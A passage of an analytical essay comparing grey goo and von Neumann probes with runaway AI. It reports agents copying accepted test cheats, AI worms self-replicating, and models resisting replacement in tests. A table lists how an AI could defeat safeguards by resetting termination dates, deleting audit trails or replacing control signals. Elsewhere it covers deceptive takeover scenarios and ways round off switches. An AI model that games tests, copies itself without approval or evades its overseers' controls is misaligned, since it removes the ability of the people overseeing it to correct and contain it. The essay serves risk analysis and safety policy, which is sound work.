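The habit mostly faded outside the conversation in which an agent picked it up. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work. When fresh agents took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rule. Starting afresh therefore removed most of the effect, but an AI that ran for months with a shared memory might rarely do so.

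Cheating on a test is also a much smaller change than acquiring a new final goal, and not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside the laboratory in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The agents that found the board had probably already begun looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

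### The race to the next star

Competition can also change what a population does when every member competently pursues its own goal. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked how settlers would behave at the edge of an expansion through space. In the paper, each colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, and then launches "seeds" to found new colonies. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever gets there first.

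Let x be the distance between one colony and the next, T the time from one landing to the next, N the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. The colonies at the front end up with the strategy that gives

the largest possible x/T for which N/A ≥ 1

If more than one seed per colony survived, a lineage could launch fewer but faster seeds and take the next stars first. Other lineages would have to do the same or fall behind, until only one seed per colony survived. Each colony at the front would then use everything it could to get a single seed to the next star, and most of its seeds would be lost on the way.

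A lineage that kept some resources for art, science or the comfort of its members would travel more slowly. If it were only 1 percent slower, it would be 100 light years behind by the time the leaders had travelled 10,000, and others would already have claimed the stars it reached. Hanson compared the expansion to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched, because the settlers would use only resources that brought quick benefits.

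Hanson assumed that settlers' values vary or mutate, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to decide the outcome. A single AI that made exact copies of itself might avoid this, because the copies would have no differences for selection to act on. *Space races*, a paper on rapid settlement, points out that Hanson's short hops allow many generations for selection to work, while launching directly to distant galaxies allows few. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme has only two or three generations.

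Several AIs with different goals would supply the variation without any copying errors. They would not necessarily lose those goals in the race for resources. An AI that wanted to build something worthwhile could expand as fast as its rivals and start building only when there were no more stars to claim. An instruction to wait would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. Machines could probably be made patient enough to do this more easily than people could, but waiting would not recover the resources already used up in the race.

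In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. If rival AIs could agree to divide the stars and enforce the agreement, they would have no reason to burn resources for speed. Without an enforceable agreement, each might have to consume all it could just to keep up, even if none valued expansion for its own sake.

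## Where does the grey goo comparison hold for AI, and where does it break down?

Rival AIs racing to the next star could strip a region of its resources as thoroughly as grey goo would, whatever their goals. But very different processes can produce similar results. The table compares grey goo with a von Neumann probe and two forms that a runaway AI might take.

| Feature | Grey goo | Von Neumann probe | AI copying itself across computers | AI directing an industrial economy |
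|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why it copies | Copying is its built-in behaviour | More probes serve its mission | Somebody told it to, or copies help with its goal | More factories help with its goal |
| Feedstock | Living matter | Asteroids, moons and starlight | Computers that already exist | Ore, energy, land and existing industry |
| What sets its pace | Waste heat, and distance if it starts in one place | Travel and building time | Finding and breaking into suitable machines | Building time, chips and the slowest task |
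| What would make it stop | Lack of feedstock, or destruction | Its instructions, or a lack of new stars | Defenders who remove copies faster than they spread, or a goal it has met | Loss of supplies, overheating, or a goal it has met |
| How it meets resistance | In whatever way its designer built in | As well as its onboard AI can plan | It tries another attack, or hides | It can bargain, pay, wait or use force |
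| How visible it is | Obvious if fast, easy to miss if slow | Easy to miss unless it consumes whole worlds | Visible in network traffic, unless it blends in | Obvious, but it may look like ordinary growth |
| Whether it needs copies | Yes | Yes, to reach many stars | Yes, though the AI could rent computers instead | It needs more factories, but not more AIs |

The last two columns could describe one AI at different times. It might copy itself across computers, earn money with them, and spend the money on factories. Grey goo cannot change its methods like this.

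### What the comparison gets right

Exponential growth leaves little time for a late response, and grey goo illustrates this well. Suppose that defenders notice a replicator once it has used a fraction f of its feedstock. If its doubling time T stays the same, the time they have before the rest is gone is

T × log₂(1/f)

If they notice at 1 percent, 6.6 doublings remain before 100 percent. That takes 11 minutes for Freitas's fastest goo (ignoring the heat limit), about ten days for the worm that Guan and colleagues tested, and nearly six years for an economy growing at Binder's first central estimate.

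People might respond too late in all three cases, but for different reasons. Nobody can organise a defence in 11 minutes. Six years is long enough to pass laws, but the early growth of an AI-run economy would look like a boom, and many of the people able to stop it would be making money from it.

Grey goo also shows that a machine can do enormous harm without malice. If two equally capable AIs wanted to cover farmland with solar panels, and one hated people while the other was indifferent to them, a farmer would lose the farm to either. The difference would matter more to someone on a rocky island with nothing the AIs could use, because only the AI that hated people would have a reason to go there.

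How much an indifferent AI harms people depends on how much it needs the same resources they do. Grey goo needs the carbon in their bodies, so the overlap is nearly complete from the start. An AI would at first need chips, electricity and money, and people can lose much of these and survive. The overlap would grow as the AI's factories took up the land, water and sunlight that people use to grow food.

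Both would also ignore what people used the resources for. Goo would digest a library as readily as a dead tree, and an AI might take over a hospital's computers with no regard for the patients. But the AI could know what the computers were doing, and it would often benefit from keeping what it took in working order. A working power station, for example, would be more useful to it than scrap metal. An AI could therefore take control of a great deal while leaving it running, which would be harder to notice than a spreading patch of goo.

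Physical limits constrain the growth of any replicator, and waste heat is the clearest example. An AI has more room to grow within these limits because it can redesign its machines to waste less energy or move them into space, while grey goo keeps the efficiency its designer gave it. In either case, the limits do little to protect people, because the heat would ruin harvests well before it stopped the machines.

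### Goo that can plan

To see what planning adds, suppose grey goo had a mind but was no better at copying itself. It would want as many copies as possible and could work out how to get them.

Grey goo that could plan would probably wait to multiply until the wind had spread it around the world, because goo that starts in many places covers the Earth far sooner than goo that starts in one. While it spread, there would be too little of it to warm anything. If people found a chemical that dissolved its shell, it would try a different shell. It might clean up oil spills for a fee to delay the day when people turned against it. It would also look for material beyond the living world, because the asteroid belt has nearly 500,000 times the mass of all life on Earth.

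This goo is much more dangerous than the original, although it copies itself no faster. The worm Guan and colleagues tested had a similar advantage over ordinary worms because its language model could find new attacks.

Bostrom's 2014 account of how an AI might take over centres on abilities of this kind. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology, and making money. The list does not include copying itself. In the accompanying scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and acts openly only when it is ready, none of which grey goo can do.

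The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence brings so much more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increases before humans evolved had no such effect. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but have never ruled them, and Davis asked whether a supercomputer might stand in the same relation to people.

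Davis is right that planning is not enough by itself. A brilliant planner with no money, machines or network connection could do very little. But this is less reassuring when people have already given an AI agent accounts, tools and permission to run programs.

People could also defend themselves against goo that plans by bargaining with it, which is impossible with ordinary goo. They could offer it metals that it found hard to extract, or threaten to destroy its colonies. Such a deal would last only while the goo expected to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

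### A planner that cannot copy itself

If a grey goo replicator could not copy itself, it would remain a single machine, too small to see under an ordinary microscope, and would pose no danger.

An AI under the same ban would run in one data centre. It could not copy its weights, start a second version of itself or train a successor. But it could still write software for money, buy companies, hire people and persuade officials. It could also direct factories that built more factories, since the ban covers only the AI.

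Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed a case of this kind, in which an AI only trades shares but does it so well that it comes to own a large part of the world's wealth. One reader replied that governments would close the stock markets before allowing that. This seems likely if a single trader became conspicuously rich in a single market, but less likely if the AI owned thousands of firms under different names and its human partners were getting rich too.

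Under the ban, the AI would run in only one building, and somebody could shut it down by cutting off the electricity there. On Earth, copies would therefore help it survive more than they would help it acquire resources.

An AI would not need to copy itself to grow, because it could add processors and run as one larger system. A signal can reach the other side of the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so computers on every continent could work together. Running as one system is not practical across the distance between stars, so an AI expanding to another star would have to send a copy or something else it trusted.

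Tests of self-replication therefore cover only part of the danger. An AI that failed every task in RepliBench might still gain control of a great deal that people had built.

An AI with a limited goal also differs from grey goo. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes an exception for agents that are easy to satisfy or care only about the near future, even if they always maximise something.

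Grey goo's growth in its first hour is a good guide to what it will do next, but measuring an AI's growth is no substitute for finding out what it is trying to do. Suppose that one AI has to raise £20,000 for a church roof by Christmas, and another has to raise as much as possible for the same church. In the first week they might send the same letters to the same people, and nobody could tell them apart by how fast the money came in. When the total reaches £20,000, the first AI will stop, or at least slow down to check its sums, while the second will carry on.

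### AI as a builder of replicators

An AI might also design grey goo, or something like it, and use it as a tool. The fullest recent case for this is *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, which will build almost any protein if given the right instructions. Algae therefore show that microscopic self-replicating factories are possible.

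Next they argue that engineers can do better than evolution. Evolution changes designs in small steps that each have to be useful on their own, and it builds mostly with protein because loosely held molecules are easier to modify by accident. Engineers don't have to work this way. Their aircraft carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as those the strongest birds can carry, at more than ten times the speed.

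Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that a superintelligent AI could use ribosomes to make small tools, use those to make better ones, and eventually build machines of much tougher material that double in number every hour. These machines could assemble into power stations, spread unnoticed through the air and poison nearly everyone at the same moment, or kill people "incidentally" while harvesting the Earth's resources.

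Yudkowsky and Soares write that Freitas's machines, living on sunlight and air, could black out the sky in under three days while also consuming the biosphere, but in his paper the dust that darkens the sky feeds on the air, and a separate calculation covers the machines that eat living things. Their treatment of his times as a middling estimate is better supported. They think Freitas was wrong to assume that a single hit from radiation would disable a machine, and that machines would therefore need heavy shielding. They suggest that the physical limit for consuming the biosphere might be three hours or thirty days, but "almost surely not three years".

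Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, were more worried about nanotechnology's effect on AI. They studied atomically precise manufacturing, which puts every atom of a product in its intended place. It could produce faster computers, which could let an AI improve itself sooner, leaving people less time to train it to behave well. For this reason, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted advanced AI to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom favoured the same order because a well-behaved AI could help manage the dangers of nanotechnology.

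Umbrello and Baum replied that Bostrom's argument assumes nanotechnology would do more harm than good, although it might make removing carbon dioxide from the air cheap. It might also make reckless AI projects easier to detect, with some loss of privacy. They still judged that its overall effect on AI risk would be harmful, and possibly large.

One argument for dismissing grey goo as too unlikely to matter is that few people want to destroy all life, and those few are unlikely to have the skill. This is a good argument about human builders, but it doesn't cover an AI. An AI could have the skill, and it might destroy life without wanting to if it built replicators to collect energy and had no reason to protect whatever was in their way.

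### The reply that the technology does not work

All of this assumes such machines can exist. In *The slow road to digital matter* (Soft Machines), the physicist Richard Jones asks why Drexler's nanotechnology has made so little progress while AI has made so much, and considers three explanations.

Some of Drexler's supporters blame a hostile scientific establishment. Jones is not convinced, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong would greatly help a scientist's career, and American disputes would not have stopped researchers in China. A better explanation is that the early proponents underestimated the practical difficulties. In 2005 Jones listed six problems they would have to solve, and he has seen little progress on them since.

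Jones's third explanation is that Drexler learned the wrong lesson from cells. At the scale of a cell's molecular parts, molecules jostle constantly, surfaces stick together, and water is so viscous that momentum hardly matters. Cells have parts that use these conditions to assemble themselves and change shape, while Drexler's rigid gears would have to resist them. If this is the real obstacle, Jones writes, "it's not clear that AI will help".

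Others think experiments would be the main limit. In *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?"*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor doubts that even a million superintelligences could invent nanotechnology in a year, because nobody could set up enough experiments in that time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect testing to be short because they see the problem mainly as one of thinking. Neither side can point to a comparable case. Thinking harder reduces the number of experiments an engineer needs, but nobody knows by how much when the chemistry is this unfamiliar.

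Recent laboratory work has weakened the claim that machines can't place atoms this way. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on silicon. Cowie and Deimert work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and their co-authors include Freitas and Merkle.

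The researchers stood single molecules upright on a surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at the top, and moved a silicon chip towards one of the molecules in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. When the carbon atoms touched a prepared spot on the chip, they bonded to it. As the chip moved away, the bond between the carbon and the molecule broke, and the carbon stayed on the chip. Future Timeline (2026) notes that this appears to avoid an old objection to molecular assemblers, because nothing has to pick up an atom and release it, as tweezers would. Smalley had argued that the atom would stick to any tool that picked it up.

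The first pair bonded correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms.

In a companion experiment on bare silicon, Blue, Morin and colleagues (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026) found that the same kind of molecule added carbon in 54 percent of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. This gives some support to Drexler's reply to Smalley that a designer who gets the wrong reaction can choose another.

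These experiments are still very far from producing a replicator. Cowie and colleagues worked at −269 °C. Each molecule could deliver its carbon only once, and chemists had made all the molecules beforehand, so closure was practically zero. Even Freitas's smallest goo machine would have about 70 million atoms. At 97 percent, the best success rate for adding carbon in these experiments, a series of just 100 placements would finish without a failure only about one time in 20.

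The critics' reply therefore still works against replicators made of diamond, but it works less well against those made of softer materials, since algae and bacteria already replicate. It also doesn't address the other ways an AI might gain resources, such as hacking, trade and ordinary factories. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their book's argument does not depend on nanotechnology.

### Would dangerous goo need intelligence?

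Grey goo might need an AI inside it as well as an AI to design it. The argument is that a machine that consumed everything would have to identify whatever it encountered and work out how to use it, and the world is too varied for one fixed routine to do this. According to the University of Toronto Magazine, Drexler and Phoenix made a related argument in 2004, that the chemicals found in nature are too varied for runaway replication.

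People would also fight back. They could dissolve, burn or starve a simple machine, and it would never learn from its losses. Only a replicator that could outthink its opponents would threaten everyone. On this view, grey goo is a less plausible version of the problem of AI with the wrong goals, and solving that problem would also deal with grey goo.

The argument holds for omnivorous replicators but overstates what other replicators would need. A machine that needed only sunlight, water and carbon dioxide could get them almost anywhere without having to identify anything. Plagues have killed millions of people without any intelligence, and a mirror bacterium would not need any either.

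Dangerous grey goo probably needs intelligence somewhere, but that intelligence can belong to the designer, and the machines themselves can be simple. An ordinary computer virus can do great damage with a trick that its author found. A clever designer could likewise give simple goo a hiding place, a head start and a delay before it attacked. An AI would matter most as the designer, or as a commander that changed the design whenever people found a defence.

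Mindless goo could still cause a catastrophe, but killing everyone would be harder. Some people would be in sealed shelters or working on countermeasures, and a replicator that could not adapt might never reach them.

### Does the fading of the fear count against fears about AI?

In *Techno-pipe dreams*, the science writer Philip Ball calls grey goo the golem of the late 1990s and compares it with the superintelligent AI that people fear today. He points out that nanotechnology, not AI, seemed likely at the time to bring both utopia and disaster. If intelligent people were so worried about something that never happened, perhaps they are making the same mistake about AI.

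The strongest argument for this view is that the two fears share a pattern of reasoning. Someone shows that no law of physics forbids a machine, works out what it could do if it existed, and then treats the engineering as a matter of time. According to *Drexler's nanotech forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers would arrive within 30 years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025, but both dates have passed without either technology arriving.

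Meanwhile, nanotechnology became useful in other forms. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* lists computer chips, most phone screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who admired Drexler's book around 1990, came to a similar view in notes on *Nanotechnology* (1995), which he revised in July 2026. He writes that molecular technology has turned out wetter and messier than Drexler imagined, and doesn't think this is because people were too stupid or stubborn to follow Drexler. AI might also change the world in useful ways without taking the form that people fear.

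The best argument against discounting the fear of AI starts with why the fear of grey goo faded, which is that nobody built the self-replicating machine. That is a good reason to stop worrying about a machine, but it does not apply to AI, which companies have built and sold to a large part of the world. Gizmodo's *Remember when nanotech was the next big thing* also reports that investors put billions of dollars of venture capital into nanotechnology and hundreds of billions into AI.

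The record of past alarms is also less informative than it looks, because nobody would be here to count a warning of human extinction that had come true. Every past warning of extinction must therefore have been false, premature or successful in preventing the disaster, however great the danger was.

Predictions short of catastrophe are a fairer test of the two fears, because people would still be alive to check them. Believers in grey goo expected working assemblers, but nobody has built one. People worried about AI expected systems that could break into computers, copy themselves and sometimes resist replacement. Researchers have now seen all three in tests, though mostly in situations they had set up for the purpose.

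Dismissals have been wrong too. Time's *The dark side of science* reports that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the practical use of nuclear energy "moonshine". The first reactor started up nine years later.

On balance, the fading of fears about grey goo is a good reason to distrust confident timelines and to doubt that an AI would find nanotechnology easy. It is only weak evidence about whether an AI would seek resources without limit. That depends on the AI's goals and capabilities, whereas grey goo had no goals and was never built, so it could not be tested.

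### The probe is a closer model

A von Neumann probe resembles an AI more than grey goo does, partly because it needs an AI on board to make decisions far from home. It also copies itself to carry out a mission, so it could stop when the mission was complete. And while grey goo only produces more goo, a probe first builds up an industry and then uses it for something else.

Olson makes a related point about civilisations that expand as fast as they can. He sees their expansion as an engineering project with a goal, rather than the spread of a growing population. The goal might be to build a brain a billion light years across, or to rearrange matter so that the expansion of the universe doesn't carry it out of reach. An observer would need to know the project's purpose as well as its doubling time to predict how it would develop.

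But the probe is a misleading model of AI on Earth in several ways. The distances between stars limit how fast it spreads, and a computer network has no such distances. A probe must make every part it needs because no supplier is within reach, but an AI on Earth can grow for years on chips that people make. Those suppliers could cut the AI off, which nobody can do to a probe. A probe also usually arrives at places where nobody lives, while nearly everything an AI could use on Earth already belongs to somebody. From the start, the AI would have to buy resources, steal them or persuade their owners to hand them over.

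SEED, the package of robots on Freitas's probe, would spend centuries on an empty moon growing into a factory. If it landed in the port of Rotterdam instead, with an AI in charge that could talk to people, it would find steel, electricity, cranes, spare parts and skilled workers within a few kilometres. It would do better to rent a warehouse, order parts and hire people than to dig for ore, and it might never need to build a second SEED.

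## Do the safeguards proposed for grey goo work for AI?

Engineers designed most of the safeguards against grey goo for machines that could not plan. An AI that can rent a warehouse and hire people can also look for ways around the limits its builders set. The safeguards that carry over best to AI are those that leave humans in charge of the essential controls.

### Factories instead of free-living machines

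In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in "Safe exponential manufacturing" that nanotechnology did not need free-living replicators. A factory the size of a desktop printer could use vast numbers of tiny machines, fixed in place, to join molecules into small blocks and small blocks into larger ones until they had a finished product. That product could be another factory, so output could still grow exponentially, but none of the machines inside could feed on natural materials or evolve. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release about the paper, compares a machine removed from such a factory to "a light bulb pulled from its socket".

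The argument rests partly on incentives. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that factories would be simpler and more efficient than swarms of replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. He thought the main danger was how people would choose to use the technology in a competitive world. He and Phoenix were more worried about non-replicating weapons, which would be easier to build than grey goo and more likely to attract investment.

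Incentives do not stop someone who wants a dangerous replicator. Freitas and Merkle conceded that a safe design does not prevent anyone from building an unsafe one. Phoenix and Drexler wanted the law to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a model that stays in its owner's data centre and answers requests. Its weights do nothing until a computer runs them, much as the tiny machines do nothing outside their factory. But stolen weights can run on any suitable computers, which companies rent out worldwide, whereas the machines depend on a specialised factory.

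### Services instead of agents

Drexler applied similar reasoning to AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that AI could become superhuman at every kind of task without any single system that pursued its own goals in the world. People could instead use many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design circuits, for example, while another checked the designs. Even AI research could work this way, so AI could speed up its own progress without any one system rewriting itself.

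A service with a fixed budget never has to decide whether to acquire more resources, so the argument for unlimited acquisition does not apply to it. But customers often want agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", that systems that choose their own actions will outperform those that only advise people, and that competition will therefore favour them. If a job takes 200 steps and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, a service that waits for approval takes up nearly seven hours of that person's time, while an agent could do the job unattended overnight.

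Drexler expected incentives to favor safety in nanotechnology because the safe factory would be cheaper than the dangerous replicator, but with AI the riskier design is often worth more. Companies were building and selling agents by 2026, and some agents had already been hard to contain. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during an internal test of its hacking skills. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, while it strengthened its safeguards.

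Drexler's services may still work if people keep to them, and many agents have bounded tasks and budgets. But anyone with access to a capable model can turn it into an agent by adding a harness, so the boundary between services and agents lasts only as long as everyone with access wants to keep it.

### Machines that wait for instructions

Von Neumann's machine carries a description of itself. In the broadcast architecture, which Drexler described in 1992 and Merkle developed, that description stays in a separate computer that people control. The computer sends one simple instruction at a time, for instance as pressure waves. Freitas and Merkle give the example "move your arm one nanometer to the left".

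The operator broadcasts instructions, and every machine in range carries them out. After enough instructions, each machine has built a copy of itself, and the population has doubled. The operator can then send different instructions to have all the machines make something useful. If the signal stops, the machines stop working. A machine that escapes has no building plans and can't build anything, which is why Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe". They point out that cells work similarly, with the nucleus sending chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes.

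The design would work well for an AI's robots, because a company could run the model on its own computers, send the robots their instructions and stop them all by cutting the connection. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested had the same weakness by accident, since many of its copies relied on other machines to run the model.

The broadcast architecture restrains only the machines that receive instructions. Its designers could assume that the sender was an ordinary computer under human control. If the sender is an AI with goals of its own, the off switch protects people only if the AI can't reach the switch or persuade whoever controls it not to use it.

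### Fuel that nature does not supply

Another safeguard is to make replicators depend on something they can't find outdoors. Freitas and Merkle proposed feeding assemblers simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so that they would not compete with living things for carbon. This alone would not confine them, since butane occurs in natural gas. A stricter version requires an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature.

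Computing hardware is AI's equivalent of a "vitamin", a component that a replicator needs but cannot make itself. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and the largest models need dozens of data-centre GPUs. Whoever controls those GPUs can deny them to a runaway copy of such a model.

However, a vitamin confines a replicator only if it is scarce outside the factory, and computers are already in homes and offices everywhere. Open-weight models can run on many of them, and even on Zhou and Freeman's television boxes. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halved every year, one of those 4-gigabyte boxes could match today's largest models, which may need 5,000 gigabytes, in a little over ten years. Controls on hardware would therefore protect against a given level of ability only temporarily.

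An AI with money could also buy its "vitamin", the input it needs but cannot make. Grey goo could not order more of a missing chemical, but an AI could rent GPUs from a willing company.

### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, helped turn such ideas into guidelines in 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, compare them to the rules biologists had adopted for genetic engineering. The guidelines state that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They suggest cheaper insurance for companies that comply and a competitive disadvantage for those that refuse. Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious" but noted that people could relax them later.

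Besides broadcast control and artificial vitamins, the guidelines recommend several features that designers could build into a replicator.

| Design feature | How it restrains a simple replicator | How an AI might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An encrypted blueprint that any copying error scrambles | A faulty copy can't reproduce, so the machines can't evolve | Copy the file exactly, or decrypt it and change it on purpose |
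| A termination date | The machine stops even if nobody finds it | Reset the clock or delete the check |
| An audit trail | People can trace where each copy came from | Delete or forge the records |
| Control signals that pass through the whole device | A part that breaks off can't work alone | Write software to replace whatever is missing |

The last column assumes that the AI can alter the system it runs on. Without that access, it would stop at its termination date. An audit trail also works better if it is on a separate machine, where the AI can't edit it.

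The guidelines had little effect on the law. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, encryption, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The final law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible.

### Targeted bans and prepared defences

Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and replicate on their own. He exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. The exemption was reasonable for simulated goo, which can't consume real matter, but an AI agent is software that can act on the world outside its own computer.

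Freitas and Merkle opposed a ban on the whole field. They argued that a ban would fail and would slow the responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blamed an 1875 British ban on private rocket experiments for German missiles later hitting London "rather than the other way around". The example is weak because Germany's missile programme had many causes besides that law.

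Their account of oil-eating bacteria is more useful. The US government banned the use of genetically engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories, which delayed oil spill cleanup by a few years. Scientists then developed improved bacteria without genetic engineering, and after field tests in 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that they removed oil at about a fifth of the previous cost. A ban on a dangerous technology is much easier to keep when a safer version works as well. For many tasks, nobody has yet found a safer substitute that can do as much as an AI agent.

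Freitas also recommended monitoring and defences that would be ready before an outbreak. This carries over fairly well to AI that spreads between computers, because security teams already watch networks and remove malicious software. Defenders could have stopped the growth of Guan and colleagues' worm by removing copies in less than 2.3 days on average, but companies typically take ten days just to detect an intrusion.

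AI could help defenders work faster, but Joy's complaint about Freitas's microscopic patrol would apply here too. A defensive AI with permission to enter and repair every computer would be a serious danger if it had the wrong goals or someone else took control of it.

### Red lines on self-replication

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and guidance. This covered exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI that trained a successor without approval would also breach it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, gave unauthorised self-replication as an example of what governments should prohibit, and asked them to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Neither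 document is legally binding.

The Beijing wording covers what an AI is able to do as well as what it does. By that standard, some open-weight models have arguably crossed the line already, because they have copied themselves in tests and nobody can recall downloaded weights. A rule against letting an AI copy itself without approval would be easier to obey, but it would take effect only once there was copying to stop.

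Companies have moved away from treating self-replication as an automatic trigger. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents show that both relaxed their rules, but they made the main changes before the twelve months in which the Palisade success rate rose. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* claims that they relaxed the rules during those months.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The change came seven months before the company released Claude Opus 4, the model that scored 6 percent. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger while still learning about the threats,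 and had concluded that replication "at the levels we initially considered" did not require the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July has neither a trigger nor a checkpoint for replication. Two of its four thresholds cover different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The misalignment threshold could cover a model that copied itself out of the company, but only if the model could also commit sabotage that made a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

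The rewrite also weakened what Anthropic commits to do at a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now presents its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and promises to delay its own work only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

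Anthropic's reason for dropping the trigger was plausible in 2024, when models were poor at copying themselves. But it applied to the levels of ability the company was considering then, and those levels have risen. The risk reports Anthropic publishes every three to six months would be a natural place to reconsider the decision, though the policy does not require them to cover replication.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* included model autonomy among the risks it scored, and allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of "research categories". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that these could pose severe risks but do "not yet meet our criteria" for tracking, and that the company was still developing ways to assess them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates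 risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger meets the criteria if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

Hacking remained a tracked category, and it has since triggered stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

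A hacking threshold would catch many of the models that could spread by breaking into computers. But difficulty breaking in did not hold Claude Opus 4 back in the Palisade tests. A model could improve at the later steps of copying, or learn to earn money and rent servers, without getting better at hacking. Replication should therefore be measured separately, even if the companies are right that it did not justify the strongest safeguards in 2024 or 2025.

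### Limits designed into probes

People who have thought about von Neumann probes have proposed limits of their own. One is to cap the number of generations. If each probe makes m copies and the line stops after g generations, the total number of probes is

(m^(g+1) − 1) / (m − 1)

A cap of 20 generations allows about 2.1 million probes if each makes two copies, and 5.2 billion if each makes three. The cap works only if every probe counts correctly, because one probe that reset its counter could start a new line.

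Ivliev would allow probes only bounded replication, with local inspections and conditions under which copying must end. The civilisation that launched them would keep the authority to terminate each one. He argues that the danger of uncontrolled replication is a reason for setting such limits rather than for sending no probes.

Distance weakens that authority. If a probe 10,000 light years away begins copying without limit, the news takes 10,000 years to reach home and the order to stop takes another 10,000 to get back. A faulty population that doubled every 1,000 years would have grown about a millionfold by then.

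Requiring probes to get permission before each round of copying would be safer, because a probe that received no reply would not copy itself. For Freitas's REPRO at Barnard's star, the exchange would take 12 years, adding about 1 percent to a 1,000-year cycle. At 10,000 light years, the wait would be 20 times as long as the cycle. Builders who wanted to fill the galaxy would eventually have to let probes inspect one another, and probes with the same software might share the same fault.

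Barlow's plan to send most probes without an assembler relies less on software, because those probes could not complete a copy even if their instructions changed. He also suggested limiting the probes' intelligence. This would make them less able to escape their restrictions, but also worse at recognising defective offspring, the task Wiley wanted to give them.

### What a planner can get round

Freitas and Merkle suggested combining dozens of safeguards to make the chance of a malfunction as low as the designer liked. If k safeguards fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is

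p^k

Five safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. This calculation holds for accidents, because a random fault in the termination date does not make a fault in the encryption more likely.

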